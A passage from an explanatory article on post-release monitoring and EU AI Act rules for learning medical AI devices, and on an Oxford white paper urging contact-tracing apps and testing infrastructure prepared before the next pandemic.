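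Monitoring after release is less settled. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, and Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new powers. Some hospital software falls outside the FDA's authority, because the law excludes certain tools that advise health professionals and let them review the reasons for the advice. In Britain, the NHS app was a certified medical device, and Kendall recalls that keeping that certification and following changes in national policy required frequent, rapid updates.

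The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has binding rules for systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, which covers label feedback. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment, much like the American change plan. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 timetable applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

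### What to have ready before an outbreak

*Digital pandemic preparedness* (Kendall, Abeler-Dörner and Fraser, 2026), a white paper published on 19 November 2026 by the Oxford team behind the NHS app studies, covers what health agencies should prepare in advance. It argues that digital tools supported the response to COVID-19 but arrived late and had limited impact, and it sets out requirements for tools that would work across a range of diseases and settings.

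At least 90 countries launched contact-tracing apps, with an estimated 600 million users, according to Oxford Martin School's *Researchers urge significant ‘peacetime’ investment in contact tracing apps*. In some countries, few people used the app and it had no measurable effect. Many apps appeared only after the first wave and shortly before vaccines. Christophe Fraser, who directs the Oxford programme, wants governments to have apps ready for the first days of the next pandemic and to build trusted infrastructure that works across systems beforehand. The team also says the benefits depend on fair access and public trust.

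Their other main request concerns testing, on which contact tracing depends. An app can add users quickly, but laboratories can process only a limited number of tests a day and take time to return results. The white paper therefore suggests a role for symptom-based alerts and rapid home tests. Both would speed up warnings but also change the labels. A reported cough is much weaker evidence of infection than a laboratory result, and a home test misses more infections, so a model trained on one kind of label would need recalibrating when the agency switched to another.

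Kendall also proposes using incoming app data to repeatedly improve the risk thresholds during an outbreak. To do this from the first wave, an agency would need to have the link between exposures and test results, users' consent to random sampling, and the version log in place at launch, because it could not reconstruct missing records later.
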